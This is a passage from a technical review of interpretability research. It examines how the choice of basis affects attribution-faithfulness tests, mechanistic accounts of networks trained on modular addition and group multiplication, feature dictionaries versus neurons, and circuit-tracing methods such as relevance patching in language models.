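$$\Phi^*=\big(\mathbb E[II^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb E\big[I\,(f(x)-f(x-I))\big]$$

whenever the inverse exists. For a given model and input, nothing except the distribution of perturbations affects this solution. Whoever chooses the perturbations has therefore also chosen the winning explanation.

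Yeh and colleagues recover several familiar methods this way. Tiny changes to single coordinates make the gradient optimal. Setting single coordinates to zero gives occlusion, and removing random groups of coordinates with particular probabilities gives Shapley values. Both of these require multiplying the coefficients by the input. They also use the formula to design new methods, such as one that removes random square patches from images.

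The choice of basis affects infidelity through $I$. Take $f=x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), where the output is 1. Removing either $x_1$ or $x_2$ lowers the output by 1, so the best coefficients for a test that removes one of them at random are (1, 1). In the rotated coordinates, $v$ is already zero, and removing $u$ sets both original variables to zero. This also lowers the output by 1, so the two coefficients should add to 1, and (½, ½) fits exactly. The table gives the infidelity of both explanations; lower is better.

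| Coefficients for $x_1, x_2$ | Test removes $x_1$ or $x_2$ | Test removes u or v |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1), from occlusion in $x_1, x_2$ | 0 | 0.5 |
| (½, ½), from occlusion in u, v | 0.25 | 0 |

Each explanation is perfect in its own basis and wrong in the other, and no pair of coefficients is perfect in both.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves a more general result for explanations drawn from a simple class, such as linear functions, when no member of the class fits the model everywhere. For any explanation that works on one set of perturbations, there is another set on which its largest error is at least as big as the smallest worst-case error that the class can achieve. The proof finds an input where the explanation fails and draws perturbations on the line towards it. That input may be far from anything a user cares about, so the theorem does not show that explanations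 fail under ordinary changes of basis. The $x_1x_2$ example shows such a failure, but only for one small function.

### Training an explainer on the test

Since the test determines which explanation is best, a developer can also train a system to produce it. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) does this with the method Ra-NEM. A separate network reads the classifier's internal activations and scores every pixel. During training, the system picks a random number $k$, keeps the $k$ highest-scoring pixels and replaces the others with zeros, noise or a blurred copy. It then adjusts the scoring network to raise the probability the classifier gives its original prediction. The average of this probability over $k$ is the area under the insertion curve.

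Selecting the top $k$ pixels is a yes-or-no operation that gives no useful gradient. Ra-NEM therefore adds random noise to the scores before sorting them, and uses a smooth approximation of the selection when it calculates gradients.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel measure faithfulness as insertion area, with blurring, minus deletion area, with zeros. Averaged over four ImageNet classifiers, Ra-NEM scored 0.494, RISE 0.422 and integrated gradients 0.374. Ra-NEM came first for three classifiers but only fifth for VGG16, where it was 0.139 behind RISE. For a ConvNeXt classifier, they also varied the replacement:

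| Replacement in the test | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zeros | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Blurred copy | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

Møller and colleagues present the identical ranking in all three rows as evidence that it is stable, but Ra-NEM was trained on the same three kinds of replacement. A better check would use a kind not used in training, or remove wavelet coefficients instead of pixels. In another test, changing a ResNet50's prediction required setting 16.8 per cent of pixels to zero with Ra-NEM and 24.2 per cent with RISE, but this test also removes pixels rather than wavelet coefficients.

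Absolute scores also transfer poorly between studies. For example, integrated gradients scored 0.191 here with zeros, but only 0.001 on the same difference in the study of wavelet maps, which also used a ConvNeXt and 1,000 ImageNet images.

A single ranking may not do well at every point of the curve. Suppose feature 1 alone gives an output of 0.5, features 2 and 3 together give 1, and neither 2 nor 3 does anything alone. The best single feature is 1, but the best pair is 2 and 3, so no ranking gets both right. Møller and colleagues prove that optimising the area also finds the best subset of every size, but their proof assumes that such cases do not occur. They concede that this assumption is arguably unrealistic for many models, though their method can run without it.

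### When a test may define the question

Tests can disagree without any of them being faulty. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the word "faithful" leaves the tester to decide which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They prove that three established criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The criteria are infidelity, sufficiency (whether the selected features alone preserve the output) and comprehensiveness (whether removing them destroys it).

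Redundant evidence is enough to produce such a reversal, even when both criteria describe the function correctly. Let $f=0.6\max(x_1,x_2)+0.4x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), where the output is 1. Keeping only $x_1$ preserves 0.6 of the output and keeping only $x_3$ preserves 0.4, so sufficiency ranks $x_1$ above $x_3$. But removing $x_1$ changes nothing because $x_2$ keeps the maximum at 1, while removing $x_3$ lowers the output by 0.4, so comprehensiveness ranks $x_3$ above $x_1$.

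Shanklin and colleagues want the setting to justify the choice of criterion. Their case study is the notice that American lenders must send to explain why they refused credit. The notice's form and legal purpose support some choices in a bank's proposed procedure but do not settle others.

The same defence applies to the perturbation basis. If an engineer wants to know whether filtering out mains hum would change a classifier's decision, a test that deletes frequencies is the right one. A method that scores frequencies will probably do well on this test, and that advantage is acceptable here. The defence does not justify citing the result as evidence that the method is more faithful in general, or comparing its score with one from a pixel test.

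Testers also need to report the basis they chose for the test. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind attribution scores, and the basis of the test would be a sensible addition. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) is a good example of open reporting. Its deletion algorithm takes the replacement rule as an input, with three options: zeros, a uniform distribution over concepts, and the average from the training data. The paper compares all methods on the same frozen classifier and uses random and reversed rankings as controls.

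### A crossed design

To measure a same-basis advantage, an experimenter would test every explanation under every perturbation basis. Let $S(a,b)$ be the score of an explanation made in basis $a$ when the test perturbs basis $b$, with higher scores better. For two bases, the advantage is

$$A=\tfrac12\big[S(a,a)-S(b,a)\big]+\tfrac12\big[S(b,b)-S(a,b)\big].$$

This is the average lead of the explanation that matches the test, which statisticians call an interaction. If one explanation is better by the same amount in both tests, its lead cancels out, and so does the effect of one test giving every explanation lower scores. In the infidelity example above, the matching explanation has the smaller error by 0.25 in one test and by 0.5 in the other, so the advantage is 0.375. The same calculation for leave-one-out and Marg, using the deletion and replacement tests, gives about 0.04. Both tests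 work on the same units, so this figure concerns two ways of altering words.

The cancellation works only if the two tests use comparable scales, and equal percentages of features do not guarantee this. *Explanation Space* (2024) warns that a classifier wrapped to accept frequencies may be more sensitive to perturbation than the same classifier taking time points as input. The paper's faithfulness test replaces every feature whose score is non-negligible, so the amount removed varies from map to map.

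Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, correct a similar problem in language models. In the tests they examined, each word's score is its probability of staying in the text, so a method with higher average scores keeps more words and can look better for that reason alone. They raise all of a method's scores to the power that makes their average equal a fixed target, and repeat the test for a range of targets. With the amount of retained text matched, no method dominated the test of whether the retained words are sufficient.

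For images and sounds, experimenters could match the distance between the original and altered inputs across bases. Orthogonal wavelet and Fourier transforms preserve this distance, so it can be compared directly. Experimenters could also subtract the effect of removing random features of the same total size. Kechris and colleagues include a random control for a model of brain recordings. Deleting the most important of several independent components changed the output by 0.177, while deleting a random one changed it by 0.0083. Controls like this in both bases would show how much each ranking improves on chance, even if the model is more sensitive to changes in one basis than in the other.

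Converting an explanation into the other basis is harder. Integrated-gradients scores convert exactly if the analyst has kept the displacements and average gradients. The two rows of the design are then identical, and the same-basis advantage is zero. A finished heat map can only be converted by an approximate rule, such as giving each wavelet coefficient the average score of the pixels it covers. Any information lost in this conversion would look like a same-basis advantage. Testing in a third basis would help, because both maps would then need converting.

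No published study appears to have run the full design. Kechris and colleagues tested time rankings only in the time domain and frequency rankings only in the frequency domain. The two scores for the wavelet method WCAM also come from two different maps, each scored in its own basis. *Time is Not Enough* (2024) compares several methods in the time and time-frequency domains, apparently with the same limitation. There, LIME scored higher in the time-frequency domain on seven of nine datasets, but by less than 0.01 on five of them. Ju and colleagues come closest, because they tested every method under every scheme, but all their schemes alter words.

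## Small networks whose computation is known

Faithfulness tests are hard to judge partly because nobody knows what a large classifier computes. A small network trained on an exact task is a better standard, because researchers can work out its algorithm from the weights and then check which coordinates reveal it.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to compute $a+b$ modulo 113, where sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, which it first memorised. After around 10,000 passes through these pairs, it also became accurate on the rest, a delayed jump called grokking.

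The trained network represents each number as an angle. For a frequency $k$, write $w_k=2\pi k/113$. The embedding of $a$ contains $\cos(w_ka)$ and $\sin(w_ka)$, the coordinates of a point on a circle. The attention and MLP layers combine the points for $a$ and $b$ using the identity

$$\cos(w_k(a+b))=\cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)-\sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$$

and its counterpart for the sine. The output layer gives each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which peaks at the correct answer, and adds up these scores over several frequencies.

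A twelve-hour clock shows why one frequency is not enough. For 9 + 5 = 2, a frequency of 30 degrees per hour gives the correct answer a score of 1, only slightly above the 0.87 for its neighbours, 1 and 3. Adding a second frequency of 150 degrees per hour raises the correct answer's total score to 2 and lowers its neighbours' scores to 0. The highest-scoring wrong answers now score 1.

The Fourier transform in this analysis runs over the input numbers, so it describes how an activation varies with $a$ and $b$. The embedding has sizeable components at only six of the 56 frequencies, and the later layers use five of them. The matrix that maps the 512 hidden neurons to the outputs reads almost entirely from ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. In the neuron basis, the same computation involves hundreds of neurons. A single frequency explains over 85 per cent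 of the variation in each of 433 neurons, and for 44 of these it is frequency 14.

A change of basis would affect these two descriptions differently. A reversible rotation after the ReLU would leave the outputs and their five frequencies unchanged, and the ten directions would rotate too. But each new coordinate would mix several frequencies, so the grouping of neurons by frequency would disappear.

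Nanda and colleagues tested the algorithm by removing Fourier components from the outputs. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Keeping only 40 of the 12,769 components lowered the loss by 70 per cent. They also projected the hidden activations onto the ten directions, which halved the loss. Removing only those directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than guessing uniformly.

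Part of this agreement follows from the task. Any network scores that depend only on $a+b-c$ can be written exactly as a sum of waves of this kind. A perfect lookup table would use all 56 frequencies equally, so the informative finding is that this network needs only five.

### Clock and pizza

Other networks may do the middle step differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues used the name "clock" for the algorithm described above, and found that some models learn an alternative, the "pizza", and that one model can contain several algorithms in parallel.

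The pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint lies along the angle halfway between them, and it moves towards the centre as the points move apart. The scores therefore have an extra factor:

$$\left|\cos\!\big(w_k(a-b)/2\big)\right|\,\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The Fourier ablation could not distinguish these algorithms. The extra factor averages about 0.64, so keeping only the components at the key frequencies would turn a pizza network's scores into roughly $0.64\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which are the clock's scores on a smaller scale. A pizza network would therefore appear to confirm the clock account. The share of variance explained is more useful, because the clock's terms would explain only about 81 per cent of the variance in a pure pizza network's scores. Nanda and colleagues found that these terms explained 95 per cent in their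 network.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the various solutions share one abstract algorithm. That account has to accommodate differences reported in the earlier work the paper surveys: one-layer transformers used three to eight frequencies, one-layer MLPs used all of them, and changing the training settings could produce a different mechanism. The clock and pizza accounts have the same frequencies and final cosine but differ in how the network gets from two angles to their sum. Whether they count as one algorithm or two depends on whether the description includes that step. The choice of basis does not settle this, since both accounts use the same Fourier coordinates.

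### Two accounts of group multiplication

A group is a set of reversible operations, any two of which combine into an operation in the set. One example is the six ways of rearranging the corners of an equilateral triangle. Given two rearrangements $x$ and $y$, a network has to identify $xy$, the single rearrangement that has the same effect as applying $y$ and then $x$.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explains such networks through representations, which assign a matrix to each operation. Each rearrangement $x$ of the triangle is a rotation or a reflection, so it has a 2-by-2 matrix $\rho(x)$, and multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. In this account, the network looks up $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(xy)$, and scores each candidate $z$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(xy)\rho(z)^{-1}$.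 The trace is 2 if $z$ is correct, 0 if $z$ differs from the correct answer by a reflection and −1 if it differs by a rotation. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so the clock is a special case.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) explains the same kind of network through cosets. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the full one. Combining all its members with one fixed element gives a coset, and all cosets of a subgroup are the same size. For example, the two rearrangements that send the left corner to the right corner's position form a coset.

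A neuron can help to detect whether $xy$ belongs to this coset. If the left, top and right corners have the values −1, 0 and 1, the neuron can take the value of the corner to which $y$ sends the left corner and subtract the value of the corner that $x$ sends to the right. The result is zero exactly when these are the same corner, in which case $xy$ sends left to right. If $y$ leaves the left corner in place and $x$ sends the top corner to the right, the result is −1 − 0 = −1. A ReLU turns negative values into zero, so detecting this case requires a second neuron with the signs reversed. When either neuron is active, $xy$ is not in the coset, and enough such exclusions leave only one possible answer.

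Both teams studied $S_5$, the 120 permutations of five items. Chughtai and colleagues found that the embeddings used 17 of 120 possible dimensions, which exactly matched two representations. One is the sign, a single number that records whether a permutation is even or odd, and the other uses 4-by-4 matrices. Their traces explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the outputs, and keeping only that part of the outputs lowered the loss by 70 per cent. In the hidden layer, removing the 4-by-4 component of $\rho(xy)$ raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, while removing the components of $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$ had no effect.

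Stander and colleagues recreated the setup and found that, before the ReLU, almost every neuron took only a few distinct values, each corresponding to a coset. The typical neuron worked like the triangle example, with five values instead of three. Twenty-five combinations, one for each pairing of item and position, are enough to identify any permutation. Stander and colleagues presented this as a different algorithm from the one Chughtai and colleagues had described.

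### How one network fits both accounts

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that all the networks they examined had both properties. They explained this by finding that the network stores a set of vectors that the representation only permutes, like the corners of the triangle. For $S_5$, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

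The triangle neuron has this structure, since −1, 0 and 1 are the horizontal positions of the corners, up to scale. Its input from $y$ depends only on where $y$ sends one corner, so this input is constant on cosets. The input is also a linear function of the matrix $\rho(y)$, so it belongs to a single representation. Wu and colleagues prove that any function with both properties must have this form.

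They also describe how the neurons work together. There is at least one neuron for every pair of vectors $b$ and $b'$ in the set, which makes nine pairs for the triangle and 25 for $S_5$. Write a candidate answer as $z=xgy$, where $g$ is an extra rearrangement between the two inputs, so the correct answer has no extra rearrangement. The neurons' combined score for $z$ is

$$-\sum_{b,b'} b^\top\rho(g)\,b'\;\text{ReLU}\!\left[a^\top(b-b')\right],$$

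where $a$ is the direction along which the neurons measure position. In the triangle, the ReLU keeps only the pairs in which $b$ is to the right of $b'$, so the score falls whenever $g$ moves a corner to the right. Every rearrangement except the identity moves at least one corner to the right, so the correct answer wins.

| Extra rearrangement $g$ | Trace score | Score from the formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
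| None (correct answer) | 2 | 2 |
| Swap top with left, or top with right | 0 | 0.5 |
| Swap left with right | 0 | −1 |
| Either rotation | −1 | −1 |

The table helps explain why ablations did not settle the dispute. In the triangle, the trace scores are exactly the part of the formula's scores that Chughtai and colleagues' test would keep. They account for 80 per cent of the variance, and dropping the rest widens the gap between the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one from 1.5 to 2. A network that follows the formula would therefore pass the test with a lower loss, even though its scores are not traces. As with the pizza network, projecting the outputs onto the terms of an explanation can produce the pattern that the explanation predicts.

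The experiments for the coset account were not decisive either. Stander and colleagues tested the account by altering parts of the network, and the results were consistent with it. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a model for which the account could not hold, and got results in the same direction.

Later work on networks with known mechanisms found similar problems in tests of circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ten partly synthetic networks that come with their intended circuits. They replaced some of each circuit's components to create rivals of equal size, and compared these in pairs. A faithfulness score measured how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full network's when signals from other prompts replaced everything outside the circuit. In 0.7 to 16.3 per cent of pairs, depending on the network, the circuit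 with the better score agreed less often with the full network's answers on new prompts. With zeros as replacements, the range was 8.4 to 70.2 per cent. The measure of agreement also used signals from other prompts, so it is not an independent standard, but the results show how much a ranking can depend on the replacement.

### Comparing explanations by proof

Wu and colleagues compared explanations by whether they help prove that a network is accurate. For each explanation, they wrote a verifier, a program that reads the network's weights and returns a proven lower bound on its accuracy. The verifier builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and finds the gap between its score for the correct answer and its highest score for a wrong one. It then calculates a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the gap is larger than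 this limit, the real network must answer correctly. A false explanation cannot raise the lower bound above the true accuracy.

Running the network on all 14,400 pairs of permutations gives its exact accuracy without any explanation. A useful explanation must therefore give a bound close to that accuracy in less time. This comparison does not favour either set of coordinates, as an ablation can, because it concerns the accuracy of the intact network.

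Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on $S_5$. Checking every pair took 2.20 seconds on average and gave a mean accuracy of 100 per cent. The verifier based on their own account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4 per cent, with bounds near 100 per cent for about half the networks and zero for the rest. Many of the networks with a zero bound visibly departed from the account, for example because some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Without these networks, the average bound was 91.7 per cent. The coset verifier gave a bound of zero for every network.

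This is strong evidence for the combined account in roughly half the networks, but only weak evidence against the coset account. The coset account leaves many weights unspecified, so its verifier had to rely on worst-case assumptions about them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been too pessimistic, since translating an informal explanation into a verifier requires judgement. The representation account similarly does not explain how the ReLUs multiply matrices.

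The combined account also explains why networks learn one of $S_5$'s two representations with 4-by-4 matrices much more often than the other, a result that puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The smallest set of permuted vectors for the more common representation has five members, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons. The other representation needs a set of ten, and therefore 100 neurons.

### A network with two dictionaries in one layer

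In the group networks, one richer description replaced two partial ones. Bushnaq, in *The features a model thinks in do not need to form a basis*, describes a hypothetical language model in which no single dictionary would suit all the circuits. The model has a direction for each of 1,000 animals, and all of them lie in a 50-dimensional space. Fifty attribute directions, such as size and furriness, span the same space. Any activation in it is therefore both a sum over animals and a sum over attributes:

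$$a=\sum_{i=1}^{1000}c_i\,f_i=\sum_{j=1}^{50}c'_j\,f'_j .$$

Some circuits read the animal directions, for instance to recall facts about elephants. Others read attributes, for instance to connect furry animals with allergies. The circuit for size might also apply to houses and economies.

Suppose the attribute directions are perpendicular, all directions have length 1, and only "elephant" is active, with strength 1. In the animal dictionary, the elephant circuit gets its whole input of 1 from one feature. In the attribute dictionary, the same input comes from fifty features that contribute about 0.02 each. The size circuit, by contrast, has a single connection in the attribute dictionary and a thousand small ones in the animal dictionary, although only a few animals are active on any given input. Whichever dictionary an analyst uses to draw the model's connections, one set of circuits will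 look simple and the other complicated.

Putting all 1,050 directions into one dictionary does not help. The animal sum and the attribute sum each equal the full activation, so adding them gives twice the activation. Halving every coefficient corrects the total, but the coefficients then no longer match the values that the circuits use. In this decomposition, the elephant circuit gets half its input from "elephant" and half from the fifty attributes, and every other circuit's input looks similarly mixed.

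Several commenters objected that the attributes are the real units and an elephant is only a combination of them. Such a model could not distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with the same attributes. Bushnaq replied that some combinations are still special because circuits read them, and that an analyst using only attributes would struggle to find those circuits. The same reasoning would make neurons the real units, since every feature is a combination of neurons. He added that the problem would remain if each animal also had a random direction in fifty further dimensions, which would distinguish animals with the same attributes.

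Another commenter imagined fine-tuning the model to learn the Scrabble score of each animal's name. New circuits might then read an elephant direction that includes the score, while old circuits would keep reading the original one. A tool that labelled both directions "elephant" would mislead its user. Bushnaq agreed, but thought the same thing could happen in an ordinary model whose feature directions shift during training.

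The example proves that linear features need not form one dictionary, but it doesn't show how often real models are like this. Bushnaq thinks the situation is common because he sees little reason for many separate circuits to share a basis, but he calls this a guess.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the research organisation Apollo Research, makes a broader argument against choosing a basis from one layer's activations alone. Such a method finds patterns in the activations, but the later layers may not use those patterns, and they may use directions that the method misses. The post gives four main examples:

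- Two inputs always fall on a complicated curve, but the model treats them as unrelated. A method that studies the activations may still find the curve.
- The activations lie on a curve in ten dimensions. A sparse autoencoder divides it into 500 features, while the model uses 100 directions that follow some stretches of the curve more finely than others.
- Later layers read colour and shape separately. A four-feature autoencoder instead learns red square, blue square, red circle and blue circle, because then only one feature is active at a time.
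- Ten neurons together approximate $x^2$. Only one direction in their ten-dimensional space affects the output, and nothing in the activations marks it out.

Heimersheim, in *Are the features learned by the model the same ...?*, considers a language model that never saw Wikipedia in training. A dictionary trained on that model's activations for Wikipedia text may contain a feature for Wikipedia's citation style, even though the model has no dedicated direction for it. Heimersheim proposes a test in which an analyst must tell five real dictionary features from five invented ones without access to the dataset. If the features belong to the model, the model's weights should act differently on their directions than on other directions.

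One commenter on the Apollo Research post argued that changing a feature and observing the output can show whether the model uses it. But a direction close to the right one would also affect the output, so this test has limited precision. Another commenter found that, in the $x^2$ example, the gradients of the output with respect to the neurons point in the right direction. The Apollo researchers accepted this because their complaint concerns methods that ignore downstream computation. They also agreed that transcoders have some of the same problems. If a block only rotates the curve, a transcoder may still represent the rotation as a change from one set of curve features to another.

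In a third reply, a commenter rejected the idea that a model has its own concepts to find. If an analyst has "red square" and "red circle", adding their effects gives the effect of "red", so the four-feature dictionary just describes the same computation at another level of detail. An author answered that the same argument would defend neurons, which also contain all the information in a different arrangement. The commenter thought dictionaries still had an advantage if people can understand their features but not neurons. The author and the commenter were applying different standards, and a basis could do well on one and poorly on the other. The authors conceded that their argument was not conclusive, which is why the title includes the word "may".

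*Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) treats the choice of coordinates as a hypothesis to test by experiment rather than a fact about how the model organises its computation. The analyst estimates the effect of each unit and uses these estimates to predict the results of new interventions. Persistent prediction errors suggest either that the units interact or that the basis is wrong. These two explanations are hard to separate. For example, the two inputs of the earlier function $x_1x_2$ interact, but the sum-and-difference coordinates u and v do not.

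This approach can rank bases for a stated set of interventions without assuming that a layer has one correct basis. In the animal network, each circuit reads a definite direction, but the best basis would depend on the circuit, so a search for one right basis per layer would fail.

### Choosing a basis by downstream use

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tried to choose a basis that reflects how later layers use the activations. Their method, a variant of the interaction basis mentioned earlier, works backwards from the last layer. In each layer, it finds the principal components (directions ranked by variance), drops those with almost no variance and rescales the rest. It then computes how strongly each direction affects the features of the next layer, rotates the basis to line up with the strongest effects, and drops directions that have no effect.

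In the $x^2$ example, this would work well. Only one direction affects the next layer, so the method would keep that one and discard the other nine.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the new basis with principal components alone. On a modular-addition transformer and a small image classifier, the new basis isolated more of the features that matter for later computation, with fewer interactions between them. Its features were about as easy to interpret as principal components. On two language models, TinyStories-1M and GPT-2 small, interactions were in some cases sparser than with principal components but still dense, and the features were no easier to interpret. They concluded that the method in its current form does not suit large language models.

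The method may have failed because it assumes that one small basis is enough for each layer. It allows no more features than dimensions, which rules out superposition, so it would return at most fifty directions for the thousand animals. It also gives all the circuits in a layer the same basis. The failure therefore does not show that downstream use is the wrong criterion.

### Decomposing the weights

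Parameter decomposition avoids choosing a basis for the activations by splitting the weights into simple parts. Suppose a matrix $W$ reads the animal space, and write it as a sum of terms that each read one direction $f_j$ and write to another direction $u_j$:

$$W=\sum_j u_jf_j^\top,\qquad\text{so}\qquad Wa=\sum_j u_j\,(f_j\cdot a).$$

One term can read "elephant" and another "size" without anything being counted twice, because the terms sum to the layer's output and need not sum to the activation $a$. Each circuit keeps the exact value it reads, which was impossible in the joint dictionary of 1,050 directions.

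However, the equation alone does not determine the split, because an analyst could replace the elephant term with fifty attribute terms and get the same matrix. The Apollo Research post proposes choosing the split that minimises some measure of complexity. A commenter on the animal example expected one such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, to use a "bunny" part and a "cute" part together for a particularly cute rabbit. Choosing a basis then means choosing a complexity measure, which is applied to the whole computation instead of to one layer's activations.

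A participant in Apollo Research's project reported that training with attribution scores was painful and very sensitive to settings. Another commenter pointed out that identical weights could be safe for one task and unsafe for another, depending on what the inputs represent. Even with a correct decomposition of the weights, researchers would therefore need data to label a part as, for example, "elephant".

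## Language model circuits traced through neurons and through dictionary features

Researchers can't yet read a language model's algorithm from its weights the way they did for the small networks in the previous section, so they instead compare circuits by how few units each needs to reproduce a behaviour. By this measure, dictionary features at first seemed far better than neurons, but the comparison depended on what counted as a neuron and on how researchers chose the units.

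### The original benchmark

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do", because the subject, "athlete", is singular. The benchmark has four variants, in which the verb directly follows the subject, comes after a prepositional phrase, is inside a relative clause, or comes after a relative clause. Each prompt has a counterfactual version in which a singular subject becomes plural or a plural subject becomes singular.

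Marks and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on each layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream, with 64 features per dimension. They estimated how much the model's relative probability of the two verb forms would change if a feature were given its value from the paired prompt, and kept the features with the largest effects. They then applied the same procedure to the individual coordinates of the same activation vectors, which they called neurons.

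In the feature circuits, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. Ablating a few nodes of a feature circuit eliminated the performance, but it took hundreds of neurons to do the same. These tests left the earliest layers intact because units there mostly respond to specific words and may not generalise to new sentences.

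A footnote in the paper defines a neuron as any coordinate direction, whether or not a nonlinearity precedes it. The benchmark compared learned directions with the coordinates of three kinds of vector. None of the three has a privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect their coordinates to be meaningful.

### Moving the measurement to MLP activations

Arora and colleagues repeated the benchmark on Llama 3.1 8B and added MLP activations, the numbers inside the MLP block just before the down-projection. For each of the four variants, they chose circuits using 300 pairs of prompts and tested them on 40 others. The measure $m$ is the average difference between the scores (logits) the model gives the correct and incorrect verb forms.

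To test a circuit $C$, they fixed every unit outside it at its average over a dataset. Write $M$ for the full model, $\overline C$ for the units outside the circuit and $\varnothing$ for the empty circuit, in which every unit is at its average. The two scores are

$$\text{Faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad
\text{Completeness}=\frac{m(\overline C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

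A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. (This completeness is unrelated to the property of attribution scores of the same name.) Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the full model and 1 with everything ablated. If the circuit alone gives 3.4, its faithfulness is 0.8. If ablating the circuit leaves 1.3, its completeness is 0.1.

With integrated gradients for attribution, circuits built from MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP outputs. The table shows how many units of each kind one layer of Llama has per token.

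| Units | Number per layer and token |
| --- | --- |
| Coordinates of the MLP output | 4,096 |
| MLP activations | 14,336 |
| Dictionary features of the MLP output | 32,768, plus an error vector |

The outputs have the fewest units but require the largest circuits. A neuron affects later layers by adding a multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream, and that vector usually has many nonzero coordinates. Suppose all 4,096 of its coordinates are equal and later layers respond only to the component along it. One neuron then accounts for the whole effect in the neuron basis, but each output coordinate accounts for only 1/4,096 of it, so reaching a faithfulness of 0.9 would take 3,687 of them.

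Arora and colleagues' attribution scores fit this explanation. Scores for MLP activations varied more and had more outliers, so fewer units were needed to reach the same total. The units chosen from the MLP outputs were also heavily concentrated in the last two layers, while the chosen MLP activations were spread more evenly through the model.

### Relevance patching

With integrated gradients, circuits built from MLP activations still had to be somewhat larger than those built from dictionary features. Arora and colleagues closed this gap by switching to relevance patching (RelP), which found circuits of about 200 neurons with near-perfect faithfulness and completeness.

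The most direct way to score an internal unit is activation patching, which replaces its value with the value from another prompt and records the change in the output. This takes a separate run for every unit. Attribution patching is a cheaper approximation that multiplies the difference between the two values by the gradient. RelP keeps this form but computes the gradient through a modified model:

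$$\text{RelP}_v=\big(v(x)-v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{rep}}(x)}{\partial v},$$

where $x$ is the original prompt and $x'$ its counterfactual twin. The modified model has the same outputs as the original one, but its gradients treat some quantities as constants. These are the attention patterns, the scale factor in each normalisation step, and part of the activation function.

Llama's activation function is SiLU, which multiplies a number $g$ by $\sigma(g)$, a factor between 0 and 1. The function reaches its minimum of −0.28 at $g=-1.28$. The slope there is zero, so gradient times input gives a score of zero, even though moving $g$ from 0 to −1.28 lowers the function by 0.28. RelP treats the factor as a constant, $\sigma(-1.28)=0.22$, which gives the correct score of 0.22 × −1.28 = −0.28.

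Llama's MLP also multiplies two readings of the residual stream, and another rule halves the gradient through each product. If the readings are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but gradient times input gives each reading a score of 6, for a total of 12. Halving the gradient brings the total back to 6. Arora and colleagues prove that, with this rule, the scores at each layer add up to the output when the reference is zero. If the reference is instead a counterfactual prompt with readings of 1 and 3, the product changes by 3, but the halved scores add up to only 1.5. The proof therefore does not cover the paired prompts in the main experiment, where the support for RelP is empirical.

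In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared the method with activation patching on a task in which the model must identify who receives an object. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. But when they traced dictionary features for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, RelP was only about as faithful as integrated gradients, though it needed less computation.

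The benefit of RelP in Llama also depended on the basis. It improved neuron circuits considerably, but it only slightly improved circuits of dictionary features on MLP outputs and did not improve those on the residual stream. For larger components such as attention heads, Arora and colleagues used an existing benchmark that measures how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1 across circuit sizes. RelP and a version of attribution patching both averaged 0.08, where lower is better.

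The comparison with integrated gradients applies to only one version of that method, which treats internal activations as if they were inputs and, in this experiment, took the gradient at ten points. Arora and colleagues describe several other versions and consider one of them, conductance, arguably the most principled. RelP can also be applied in different ways. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which examines whether circuits are consistent across examples, uses the same rules but takes the gradient on the counterfactual prompt.

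### Was the first result about bases?

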